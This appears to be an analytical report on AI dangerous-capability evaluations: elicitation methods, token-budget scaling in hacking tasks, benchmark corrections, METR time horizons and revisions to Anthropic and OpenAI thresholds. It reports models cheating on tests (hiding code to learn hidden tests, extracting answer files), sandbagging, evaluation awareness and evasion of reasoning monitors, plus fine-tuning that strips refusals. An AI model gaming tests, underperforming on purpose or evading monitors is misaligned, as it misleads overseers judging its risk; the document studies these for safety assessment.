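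The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on examples from a weaker model raised performance above the weaker model's own level, but not to the level the password unlocked, however many examples the researchers used. Reinforcement learning often worked without good examples if a computer could check the answers. But a model has to produce some good answers before training can reinforce them, and on a hard enough task it may never do so.

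These results make it hard to defend a negative verdict based on prompting alone, since a handful of examples might have changed it. They are less reassuring about the most dangerous abilities, because nobody can write examples for a task that a model can do but no human expert can demonstrate.

The models had also been deliberately made to hide their capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also reports positive results from training, but cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they acquired in training or because of their reasoning during the test. With ten test models and one team of testers, the study couldn't estimate how often a method would succeed in general.

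### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt. The researchers assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equivalent model from scratch.

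OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. This brought refusals close to zero and, with mild tuning, didn't harm general ability. For biology, they then trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. Part of that data came from o3, another OpenAI model, which inserted errors into published laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find.

The released model scored 0% on long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon because it refused to answer. The retrained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. It stayed below the experts' 54% on a test of finding mistakes in protocols, despite the extra data. Letting several copies vote on each answer didn't help. Across four outside tests, the retrained model did about as well as o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its High threshold.

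The cybersecurity results hardly changed. The researchers trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles, and its score on harder ones rose by less than the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tests, so removing refusals made no difference. Browsing didn't help much either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found useful information in only 4%. None of the other methods they tried added more than 4 points. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that solving 75% of the professional-level puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. An attacker could make so many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably get caught doing so on a live system.

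OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. That conclusion seems fair for August 2025, and few negative findings are based on a comparable effort.

The cybersecurity results look more likely to go out of date. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. A better scaffold can sometimes fix these problems, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was simple and that more elaborate ones had helped in other studies. They also didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Anyone with the weights can still try that or a better scaffold.

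### Hacking scores at larger token budgets

Extra run-time computation did little for gpt-oss, but newer models benefit much more from it. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the security company Irregular tested models released before and during November 2025 with unusually generous limits. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and let the models condense their earlier work to avoid running out of context. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts under the higher limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60.

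AISI found that each doubling of the token budget *B* added roughly the same number of points:

*S*(*B*) ≈ *S*(*B*₀) + *b* × log₂(*B* / *B*₀).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so *b* is about 5.4 points per doubling. If the invented developer had tested its model with 2.5 million tokens and the model gained at the same rate, its score would rise from 35% to the 50% threshold at about 17 million tokens. An attacker could get this gain by spending a few more dollars per attempt, without a new scaffold or any training.

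AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why low token limits hide the most worrying abilities. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a skilled human a minute, millions for one that would take an hour and billions for one that would take a week, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested completed its 20-hour simulated attack on a company network with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released over eighteen months on that attack and a shorter one against an industrial control system, and found no budget at which performance levelled off.

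With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours. AISI estimates that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased that length to about 14 hours. This estimate is shaky because AISI had earlier said the longest task in its suite takes 12 hours, so 14 hours appears to be an extrapolation. But even 7 hours would be a big increase for models that nobody had retrained. The trend in task length across the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

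McFadyen and colleagues, who work at AISI, checked whether this holds outside hacking. They tested six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. They ran every task five times under each condition. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was right. Larger budgets helped substantially in mathematics, on a set of very hard academic questions and in one of the two software tests. In medicine, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

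Feedback may account for some of the difference. AISI thinks that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. An attacker breaking into a computer gets that feedback while working. Somebody growing a pathogen may not learn for weeks that a step has failed, so a biology test in which the model finds out when it is right could overstate the danger. AISI's cybersecurity results shouldn't be applied to biology without separate evidence. They may not apply to all programming either, since earlier results from METR suggested that some software tasks stop benefiting from extra computation.

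Old reports that state their token limit are still useful because readers can see which results a higher limit might overturn. If a report omits the limit, readers can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the capability or because it ran out of tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets across a wide range, so that every model gets the same help. To judge how dangerous one model is, a developer should instead use the best methods attackers could get. For the invented model, the developer should therefore use the 55% result from the outsider's scaffold, even if it keeps using its own scaffold to compare updates.

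### Which old verdicts to reopen

A developer can't repeat every assessment each time somebody publishes a clever scaffold. It can limit the work by reopening a verdict only if

*T* − *S* ≤ *g*,

where *T* is the threshold, *S* is the old score and *g* is the largest gain the new method could plausibly bring. The model must also still be in use, or its weights must be where attackers can get them. Positive verdicts stay closed, except to check whether the model has now reached the next threshold up.

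Suppose a new scaffold adds between 10 and 20 points to the models that researchers have tried it on. The invented developer's main model scored 35% against a threshold of 50%, so its margin is 15 points. With the new scaffold it might score anything from 45% to 55%, and the developer should reopen the verdict. The same rule settles the developer's other models:

| Invented model | Old score | Margin | Status | Decision |
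|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 35% | 15 points | On sale | Reopen |
| Smaller model | 30% | 20 points | On sale | Reopen |
| Simple customer-service model | 12% | 38 points | On sale | Leave closed |
| Last year's model | 38% | 12 points | Withdrawn, weights secure | Leave closed unless it returns to use or the weights leak |
| Open-weight model | 32% | 18 points | Weights public | Reopen |

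Even a gain of 10 points, at the low end of the range, could take the model past the threshold, because a score of 35 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 43% (the one-sided 95% upper limit). A careful developer would subtract this sampling error from the margin before applying the rule, or use a larger test to reduce it.

Gains from different elicitation methods can add up. If one new method adds 8 points and another adds 9, neither alone exceeds a 15-point margin, but an attacker who combines them might gain 17. The developer should therefore compare the margin with the combined gain from everything learned since the last full assessment. Adding the gains gives only a guess, since the total may be smaller if the methods fix the same weakness, or larger if each makes the other more effective.

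A gain measured on one model may also not carry over to another. The newer models AISI tested gained more from large budgets than the older ones, so a gain measured on last year's model may be too low for this year's. It is safer to assume the largest gain seen on any comparable model until someone has tested the new one.

That test can be cheap, because the developer can begin with the 65 tasks that its main model failed. If the new scaffold solves fewer than 15 of them, its total can't reach 50, even if it solves all of the other 35. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, one try at each of the 65 tasks would cost $650, and five tries would cost $3,250. Only a model that solves at least 15 needs the full assessment. The saving is smaller in biology, where testing a new method may require a study with human participants.

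If the verdict on a hosted model changes, the developer can add safeguards, restrict a feature or withdraw the model. Stelling and colleagues argue that better scaffolding can require new safeguards even when the model's own abilities stay the same.

### Whether elicitation ever ends

A sceptical developer could object that no negative verdict would ever be final, because there is always another prompt to try. Its evaluators would spend their time getting slightly higher scores from old models while new and more dangerous ones waited to be tested. A regulator could also reject any result by saying that the testers hadn't tried hard enough.

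A common view is that elicitation should match what a realistic attacker could do. OpenAI adopts this standard in its *Preparedness Framework*. Its tests are meant to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model, using the highest-capability settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the tests should include fine-tuning.

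This is a workable standard if the developer says who the attacker is. An amateur with $500 and a state agency with $5 million can get very different results from the same model. McFadyen and colleagues therefore suggest reading the whole curve of scores against budgets, which shows what attackers could do at each level of funding. The developer should also record the date, because tokens get cheaper and a scaffold that took an expert months to build may be a free download a year later.

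Testers could also stop when a larger budget no longer improves results. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether models stop solving harder tasks as the budget grows. But a plateau may reflect a limit on turns or time rather than the model's ability, and it doesn't show what the model could do with methods the testers didn't use.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 100 attempts at $10 each produce 5 successes, each success costs $200. This cost tends to fall as the budget per attempt grows, then rise once the extra tokens go into attempts that will fail anyway. The budget where it is lowest is sensible for routine tests but a poor guide to the worst case, because somebody who expects to steal $1 million will accept a cost of $300 per success even if $200 is more efficient.

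The reply works for misuse of a hosted model, and the rule for reopening verdicts answers most of the remaining objection. A developer can close a verdict after a reasonable effort if it keeps the records and reopens the verdict when a new elicitation method threatens the margin. The reply still doesn't cover a model that might act against its developer.

Short testing time limits even assessments of misuse. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups, AISI and Apollo, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, whereas attackers have as long as the model stays available. A developer that wants to match attackers has to keep looking for better elicitation methods after release.

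### Models whose weights are public

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model, monitor how people use it or add a safeguard that users can't remove. The developer should therefore allow for future improvements in elicitation before releasing the weights, because if a later assessment changes the result, it will be too late to stop people from using the model.

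A rough calculation shows how quickly better elicitation could erase a margin. Anthropic's informal guess in 2024 was that improvements made after training were equivalent to a 3x increase in effective compute each year. If every doubling of effective compute adds 5 points to the hypothetical open-weight model's hacking score, a 12x increase would erase its 18-point margin, which would take a little over two years. If every doubling adds 10 points, a 3.5x increase would erase it in about 14 months. Both slopes are invented and the 3x is a guess, but people can keep copies of the weights for much longer than either period. An open-weight model therefore needs a larger margin than a hosted model, because the developer can't recall the weights if a later test shows that the model is dangerous.

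For gpt-oss, OpenAI also relied on how much the model would add to what attackers already had, and gave this more weight because it couldn't intervene after the release. It found that another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests. This comparison is reasonable for one release, but the researchers probably underestimated the competing models because they hadn't retrained them or given them the same tools. That would make gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. A larger problem, which Wallace and colleagues raise themselves, is that a series of releases could each add very little and still reach a dangerous level together, so a developer also needs an absolute threshold.

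Testing an open-weight model again after its release is still worthwhile. If a new scaffold makes the model competent at hacking, the people who run vulnerable systems need to know, and so does the developer before it publishes a successor. The result may also undermine later assessments that used the old model as a harmless baseline. Re-testing becomes much less useful once a more dangerous open model is available, since most attackers would switch to it. The exception is a small model that runs on an ordinary laptop, which some attackers might prefer even if it is weaker.

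## Corrected tests, changed scoring and models that recognise a test

Better elicitation can only raise a model's best recorded result, but correcting a faulty test can raise or lower it. A developer that corrects a test may therefore have to revisit findings that a model is dangerous as well as findings that it isn't. METR's unusually well-documented corrections show how much a result can change while the model stays the same.

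METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a human expert. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's public list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### A new set of tasks

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. It usually removed or updated a task because the description was confusing, the scoring had an error, or a loophole let a model pass without doing the work. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI.

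Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5's rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. If a policy had set a threshold of five hours, Opus 4.5 would have been below it on the old suite and above it on the new one. Neither result would have been conclusive, because both 95% confidence intervals included five hours, running from about 2 to 21 hours on the old suite and from about 3 to 12 hours on the new one.

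METR changed the tasks and the software at the same time, but it also ran three models on all four combinations, which helps to separate the effects. The table gives their horizons in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

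The new software lowered o3's horizon by 17% on the old tasks but raised it by 3% on the new ones. METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. But the software made some difference, since GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria when METR compared the old tasks one by one.

METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed a different scaffold, and some were too weak to affect the trend. Readers can therefore easily compare estimates from different suites by mistake. On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes, 13% longer than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 122 minutes. METR's January table has no new value for Sonnet 4.5, and comparing its old value with GPT-5's new value of 214 minutes makes GPT-5's lead appear to be 75%.

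The new suite also showed faster growth. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 131 days on the new suite, compared with every 165 days on the old one. A developer that expected horizons to grow from 5 hours to 20 would now expect this to happen more than two months sooner. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

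### A correction to the statistics

On 3 March, METR fixed a mistake in its calculations. It predicts the chance that a model completes a task of length *t* with the formula

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))),

where *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software had also included a penalty on large values of *β*, which made every curve too shallow. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks in the suite, so there are few results to show where their success rate falls to half. A shallow curve takes longer to fall that far, which made their horizons too long.

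METR (2026) explained later that month that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. If Opus 4.5 lost the full 20%, its horizon would drop from 320 minutes to 256, below the 289 it had on the original suite. METR didn't have to rerun any models, because the fix changed only the calculation. But values from before 3 March are not comparable with later ones, and the doubling time of 131 days came from uncorrected values. The corrected trend is probably a little slower, since the newest models lost the most.

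The effect of a correction can be hard to guess. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it could complete tasks of that length half the time. When METR changed the model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the changed results were strictly better. Removing the few failures on very easy tasks made the curve of success rate against task length steeper, so it crossed 50% sooner. The length of task that the model could complete 80% of the time almost doubled. Repairing a broken easy task could therefore shorten a strong model's 50% horizon, and a developer has to recalculate the horizon to know whether it does.

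A few tasks can also change the result substantially. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference from the estimate that includes them came from five research-engineering tasks that METR had taken from the RE-Bench benchmark. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised RE-Bench, so its RE-Bench scores are probably genuine.

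Trends across many models seem to survive this sort of revision better than single results do. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the differences between people.

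Even the ratio between two horizons needs careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated horizons for 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

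A dangerous capability threshold that depends on one horizon therefore needs a wide safety margin. A developer could use the trend to schedule the next assessment, but it shouldn't clear a model just because its horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes and the threshold is 5 hours.

### Scoring runs in which the model cheats

In June, METR (2026) published three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same test runs. They differ only in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

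| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to score it. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

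METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. If cheating counts as failure, the model gets no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for long tasks it never did, and the result far exceeds 16 hours, the longest time horizon for which METR trusts its suite. If METR discards those attempts, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. All three figures also depend on how much cheating METR caught, and METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

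METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was sensible given that the main test had failed, but METR would have to reassess its conclusion if OpenAI's scores turned out to be wrong or the model turned out to have jumped ahead of the trend.

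The scoring rule alone can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose the invented developer reviews its logs and finds that its model solved 35 of the 100 hacking tasks honestly, failed 45, and on the other 20 found the answer in a file it wasn't supposed to read. The score is 35% if those 20 count as failures and 44% if the developer discards them, both below the 50% threshold, but 55% if they count as successes.

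The developer should close the loophole and rerun the 20 tasks, so that it can measure the model's performance instead of arguing about how to score the original runs. It should keep the full logs because someone may later detect cheating that the first reviewers missed. It should also examine the cheating for evidence of capability. A model that breaks into the scoring system has shown some skill at hacking, though perhaps less than the task required. In a test of laboratory knowledge, reading the answer file is not evidence that the model knows any biology.

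### What the benchmark audits found

Ordinary benchmarks, even prominent ones written by experts, contain many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected version of FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. This version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix bugs in real software. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These problems, about 82 in total, make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a model that fixed every bug correctly could score only about 84% unless its fixes happened to pass the faulty tests. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some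 of the problems in training, which raises scores.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed. An audit of failures also finds mainly the errors that make scores too low. Tests that accept wrong solutions are more likely to turn up among the problems that models pass. A developer that checks only one group could bias its corrected score, even unintentionally, so it should audit a random sample of both.

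Like SWE-bench, many automated tests of hacking and AI research consist of written instructions, a software environment and a program that scores the result, so they can go wrong in the same ways. METR removed or updated 68 of its original 170 tasks (40%), although for 13 of these it revised only the estimate of how long a human would take. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a model look less capable. This is a more serious fault in a dangerous capability test than in a coding benchmark, because it can make a dangerous model look safe.

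Neither 42% nor 59.4% is a reliable estimate of the error rate of dangerous capability tests in general. In many hacking exercises the model has to find a secret string that it is very unlikely to produce by accident, so a pass is fairly reliable as long as the model didn't cheat. Biology tests often ask for written answers that experts judge. Epoch could correct a mathematics problem by working out the right answer, but no responsible tester will make a pathogen to check a disputed answer. Dangerous capability tests are also more often private, which helps keep them out of training data but means fewer outsiders can report mistakes.

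A developer can often tell whether an audit matters before repairing anything. Let *S* be the number of tasks the model solved out of *N*, *f* the number of failed tasks that turn out to be faulty, and *a* the number of passes that the scorer should not have accepted. After repairs, the score must lie between

(*S* − *a*) / *N* and (*S* + *f*) / *N*.

If the invented developer finds 10 faulty tasks among its model's 65 failures, the corrected score can't exceed 45%, and the verdict stands. If it finds 20, the score could reach 55%, so the developer has to repair those tasks and run them again. The lower limit matters for a model that has already crossed the threshold. A score of 55% with 8 doubtful passes could be as low as 47% when corrected, and the developer would have a fair case for reviewing the verdict. It should keep the model's safeguards in place during the review.

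### Models that recognise a test

Even a sound test can give misleading results if the model recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The model may still do its best, but it could also behave better than usual, which distorts tests of its conduct, or deliberately do worse, which distorts tests of its abilities.

In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured a rise in evaluation awareness from 2% to 20.6%. Testers usually look for awareness in a model's written reasoning, so they can miss a model that recognises the test without mentioning it. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and warned that better behaviour from later models might mean only that they had learned to avoid detection.

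In the newest published comparison, OpenAI's system card of November 2026 also reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests the newer model was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, so a lack of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence than it used to be. Its scores on the tests for High biological capability fell slightly, and thezvi worries that it may be underperforming on purpose, though more on general grounds than because of these scores. OpenAI treats the model as High in biology anyway, so the lower scores didn't lead it to relax anything. Hidden ability would matter more for the Critical level, where the finding is still negative.

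Evaluation awareness alone shouldn't reopen a verdict, because then no recent model would ever have a settled one. It matters only through its effect on the score. Suppose the invented model mentions being tested in 20% of its attempts, and succeeds in 15% of those and 40% of the rest, which gives its overall score of 35%. If it did as well in every attempt as in those where it doesn't mention the test, it would score 40%. That is still well below the threshold, so the verdict can stand.

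Now suppose an updated model mentions the test in 60% of attempts, with the same two success rates. Its score drops to 25%, and a developer that looked only at the overall score would think the model had become safer. A fall in a dangerous capability score should trigger an investigation if evaluation awareness rose at the same time, especially if the model improved at everything else. The developer has to compare attempts at the same task, because models may notice a test more often when the task is artificial or unusually hard.

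Evidence of deliberate underperformance is much more serious. Such evidence might be reasoning in which the model plans to fail, or a large jump in score after a little fine-tuning. The developer can then let positive verdicts stand but should reopen every negative verdict on that model, however large the margin, because a margin allows for measurement error and later progress but not for an ability the model is hiding. It should also reopen verdicts on other models that relied on those results. The new assessment should include fine-tuning, which was effective at recovering hidden abilities in the earlier experiments with password-locked models.

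### Running old and new tests side by side

A developer that replaces a test should run the old and new versions on the same models before retiring the old one. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in score came from the model or the test. METR's comparison of four combinations is a good example, though it would have been better with more models, since three can't show much about the strongest ones.

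The models should include some well below the threshold and, if possible, one above it. The invented developer can use its simple customer-service model, which scored 12% on the old test, its main model, which scored 35%, and the main model with the outsider's scaffold, which scored 55%. Suppose they score 20%, 45% and 64% on a new set of 100 tasks. The old threshold of 50% is three quarters of the way from 35 to 55, so the equivalent on the new test is three quarters of the way from 45 to 64, or about 59%. If the developer kept the threshold at 50%, it would unintentionally make it stricter, or looser if the new test were harder. At AISI's average of about $10 per attempt, running all three once on the new tasks would cost about $3,000. Sampling noise could easily shift the converted threshold by several points, but more attempts would reduce that noise.

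Every published score should also come with its scoring rule and the versions of the tasks and analysis used. METR keeps its old and new horizons available and logs its corrections by date, so readers can find out that a value from February needs adjusting.

Side-by-side runs work only where both tests give meaningful results. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, had a horizon of "at least 16 hours" according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so the old suite can't measure how far beyond 16 hours its horizon extends. METR's update of 20 November, whose title describes capabilities as "harder to measure", uses much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Evaluators can link the two suites by running weaker models on both, but for the strongest models they have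 to rely on the new results alone.

Scoring is also a problem for open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff judged them, finding none useful. Human judges can become stricter or more lenient over time, so a later comparison should give the same people old and new answers together, without saying which model wrote them.

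Developers need to run older models on new tests before withdrawing those models. METR ran an early version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew them. Outside testers can't do this once a company ends access, so a company that retires a model should keep a copy that evaluators can still run.

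## What happens to old results when thresholds are revised

A developer can overturn an old result by revising the threshold, even if the model and the test stay the same. The invented model still solves 35 of 100 hacking tasks, but its developer may lower the threshold from 50 to 30, split it into two levels, reword it or delete it. The developer needs new tests only if its existing records don't contain enough information to judge the model under the revised framework.

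If only the number in the threshold changes, the developer can compare the old score with the new number. Some changes of wording are nearly as easy to handle. Suppose the new threshold is solving half of the tasks that take an expert more than four hours. A developer that kept the result of every task can work out the new score in minutes, while one that kept only the total has to run the tasks again. If the new threshold is breaking into a company network without human help, the developer needs a different test, because results from separate puzzles can't show whether the model can do that.

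Some old verdicts carry over by logic alone. A model that fell short of a threshold also falls short of a harder one.

| Revision | Old verdict "not reached" | Old verdict "reached" |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold becomes harder to reach | Still holds | Judge the old evidence again |
| Threshold becomes easier to reach | Judge the old evidence again | Still holds |
| Threshold splits into two, either of which used to count | Holds for both | Judge which of the two the model reached |
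| Threshold now concerns a different ability | Run new tests | Run new tests |
| Threshold disappears | Keep the scores for comparison | Decide whether the safeguards should stay |

A verdict that carries over to a revised threshold is no more reliable than before, because any weakness in the original scaffold or test still affects it.

### Thresholds that split or disappear

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and the other for the ability to dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. A model that had neither ability before the split was still below both new thresholds, so Anthropic had nothing to retest.

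In October 2024 Anthropic had also downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the threshold became a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would run more tests and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but the safeguards would no longer be automatic. Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't call for them.

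OpenAI's beta framework rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in several areas, including persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium ratings and stopped rating persuasion, which it now handles through its usage rules and its work against misuse. It had rated its o1 model Medium for both persuasion and weapons of mass destruction. The weapons rating translates easily into "below High", but the persuasion rating no longer has an equivalent.

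This changed little for models already on sale, because a Medium rating had never blocked a release. But readers could no longer use a move from Low to Medium to see that a model was getting closer to a dangerous level. If a later model became persuasive enough for the old High rating, the framework would no longer require OpenAI to hold it back. A developer that drops an area should keep running a cheap test in it, so that it has a continuous record if it ever needs the threshold again.

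### Three definitions of faster AI research

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level research threshold. It added that ruling out the threshold with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it could take precautions without settling whether Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold.

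Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect. Version 3.4 has no threshold for entry-level research work, but it calls for an argument about sabotage once a widely trusted model could plausibly do lasting harm.

A company meets the current AI research threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years of ordinary progress in one. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of *G* each year, it would grow by *G*² at the doubled rate, so ordinary growth of 9x would become 81x.

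The February 2026 wording could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity. After readers pointed this out, Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the progress of AI capabilities as a whole. On its website, Anthropic called this a minor update that didn't significantly change the substance, and in its change log it wrote that the revision "involves some substantive changes".

The choice of meaning makes a big difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal polls that autumn, Anthropic's staff said they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model as they would have been without AI. If the polls were accurate, the company would have been far past the February threshold, read as a measure of productivity. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, and faster individuals don't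 necessarily make a whole company faster.

Anthropic revised the threshold again in July to cover a case in which AI tools speed up research while other factors slow it down. Suppose a company used to gain 10 points a year on some index without help from AI. Easy improvements then run out, and it would gain only 5 points a year without AI, but AI doubles that to 10, the same rate as before. Under version 3.4, this does not meet the threshold, because progress must be twice as fast as both the rate expected without AI and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly.

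Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady trend gives less cause to expect. This is a fair view of the danger, but it suits the safeguards less well, because monitoring research done by AI is useful as soon as AI does much of the research, whether or not the overall pace is rising. The July version also took effect only a week before the date as of which Anthropic assessed its models in its August Risk Report.

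### The threshold for novel weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who might build such weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model meets the new definition if a well-funded team could use it to do work, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and if the weapon could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

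Substituting for an expert takes more than giving significant help, so a model that hadn't reached the old threshold needed no new assessment. Models that might have reached it were harder to judge. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold. The revision could therefore have changed the verdict on models that may give this much help, even though their abilities stayed the same.

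The tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, show how the same evidence can support two verdicts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked with the model on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. The model seems to have helped significantly. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

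But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model judged poorly which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. A world-leading specialist would presumably do better. thezvi agrees that the model hasn't reached the new threshold, but asks what result would have counted as reaching it. Anthropic should specify this before the next exercise, because otherwise it can treat every result as one more modest improvement.

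The new definition describes a more specific danger, and almost any useful scientific tool gives some help. But Anthropic could have kept the old threshold as an earlier warning level with lighter safeguards, which would have preserved the finding that its models might be past it. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models this year, though the report doesn't connect that decision to the new definition. The looser safeguards make it more important to know which verdicts depend on the new wording.

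### METR's measurement of Anthropic's progress

Anthropic concluded in August that it had not yet met the AI research threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's own figures that the factor was 1.97. Anthropic's statement was literally true, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July, although METR considered it plausible that it had.

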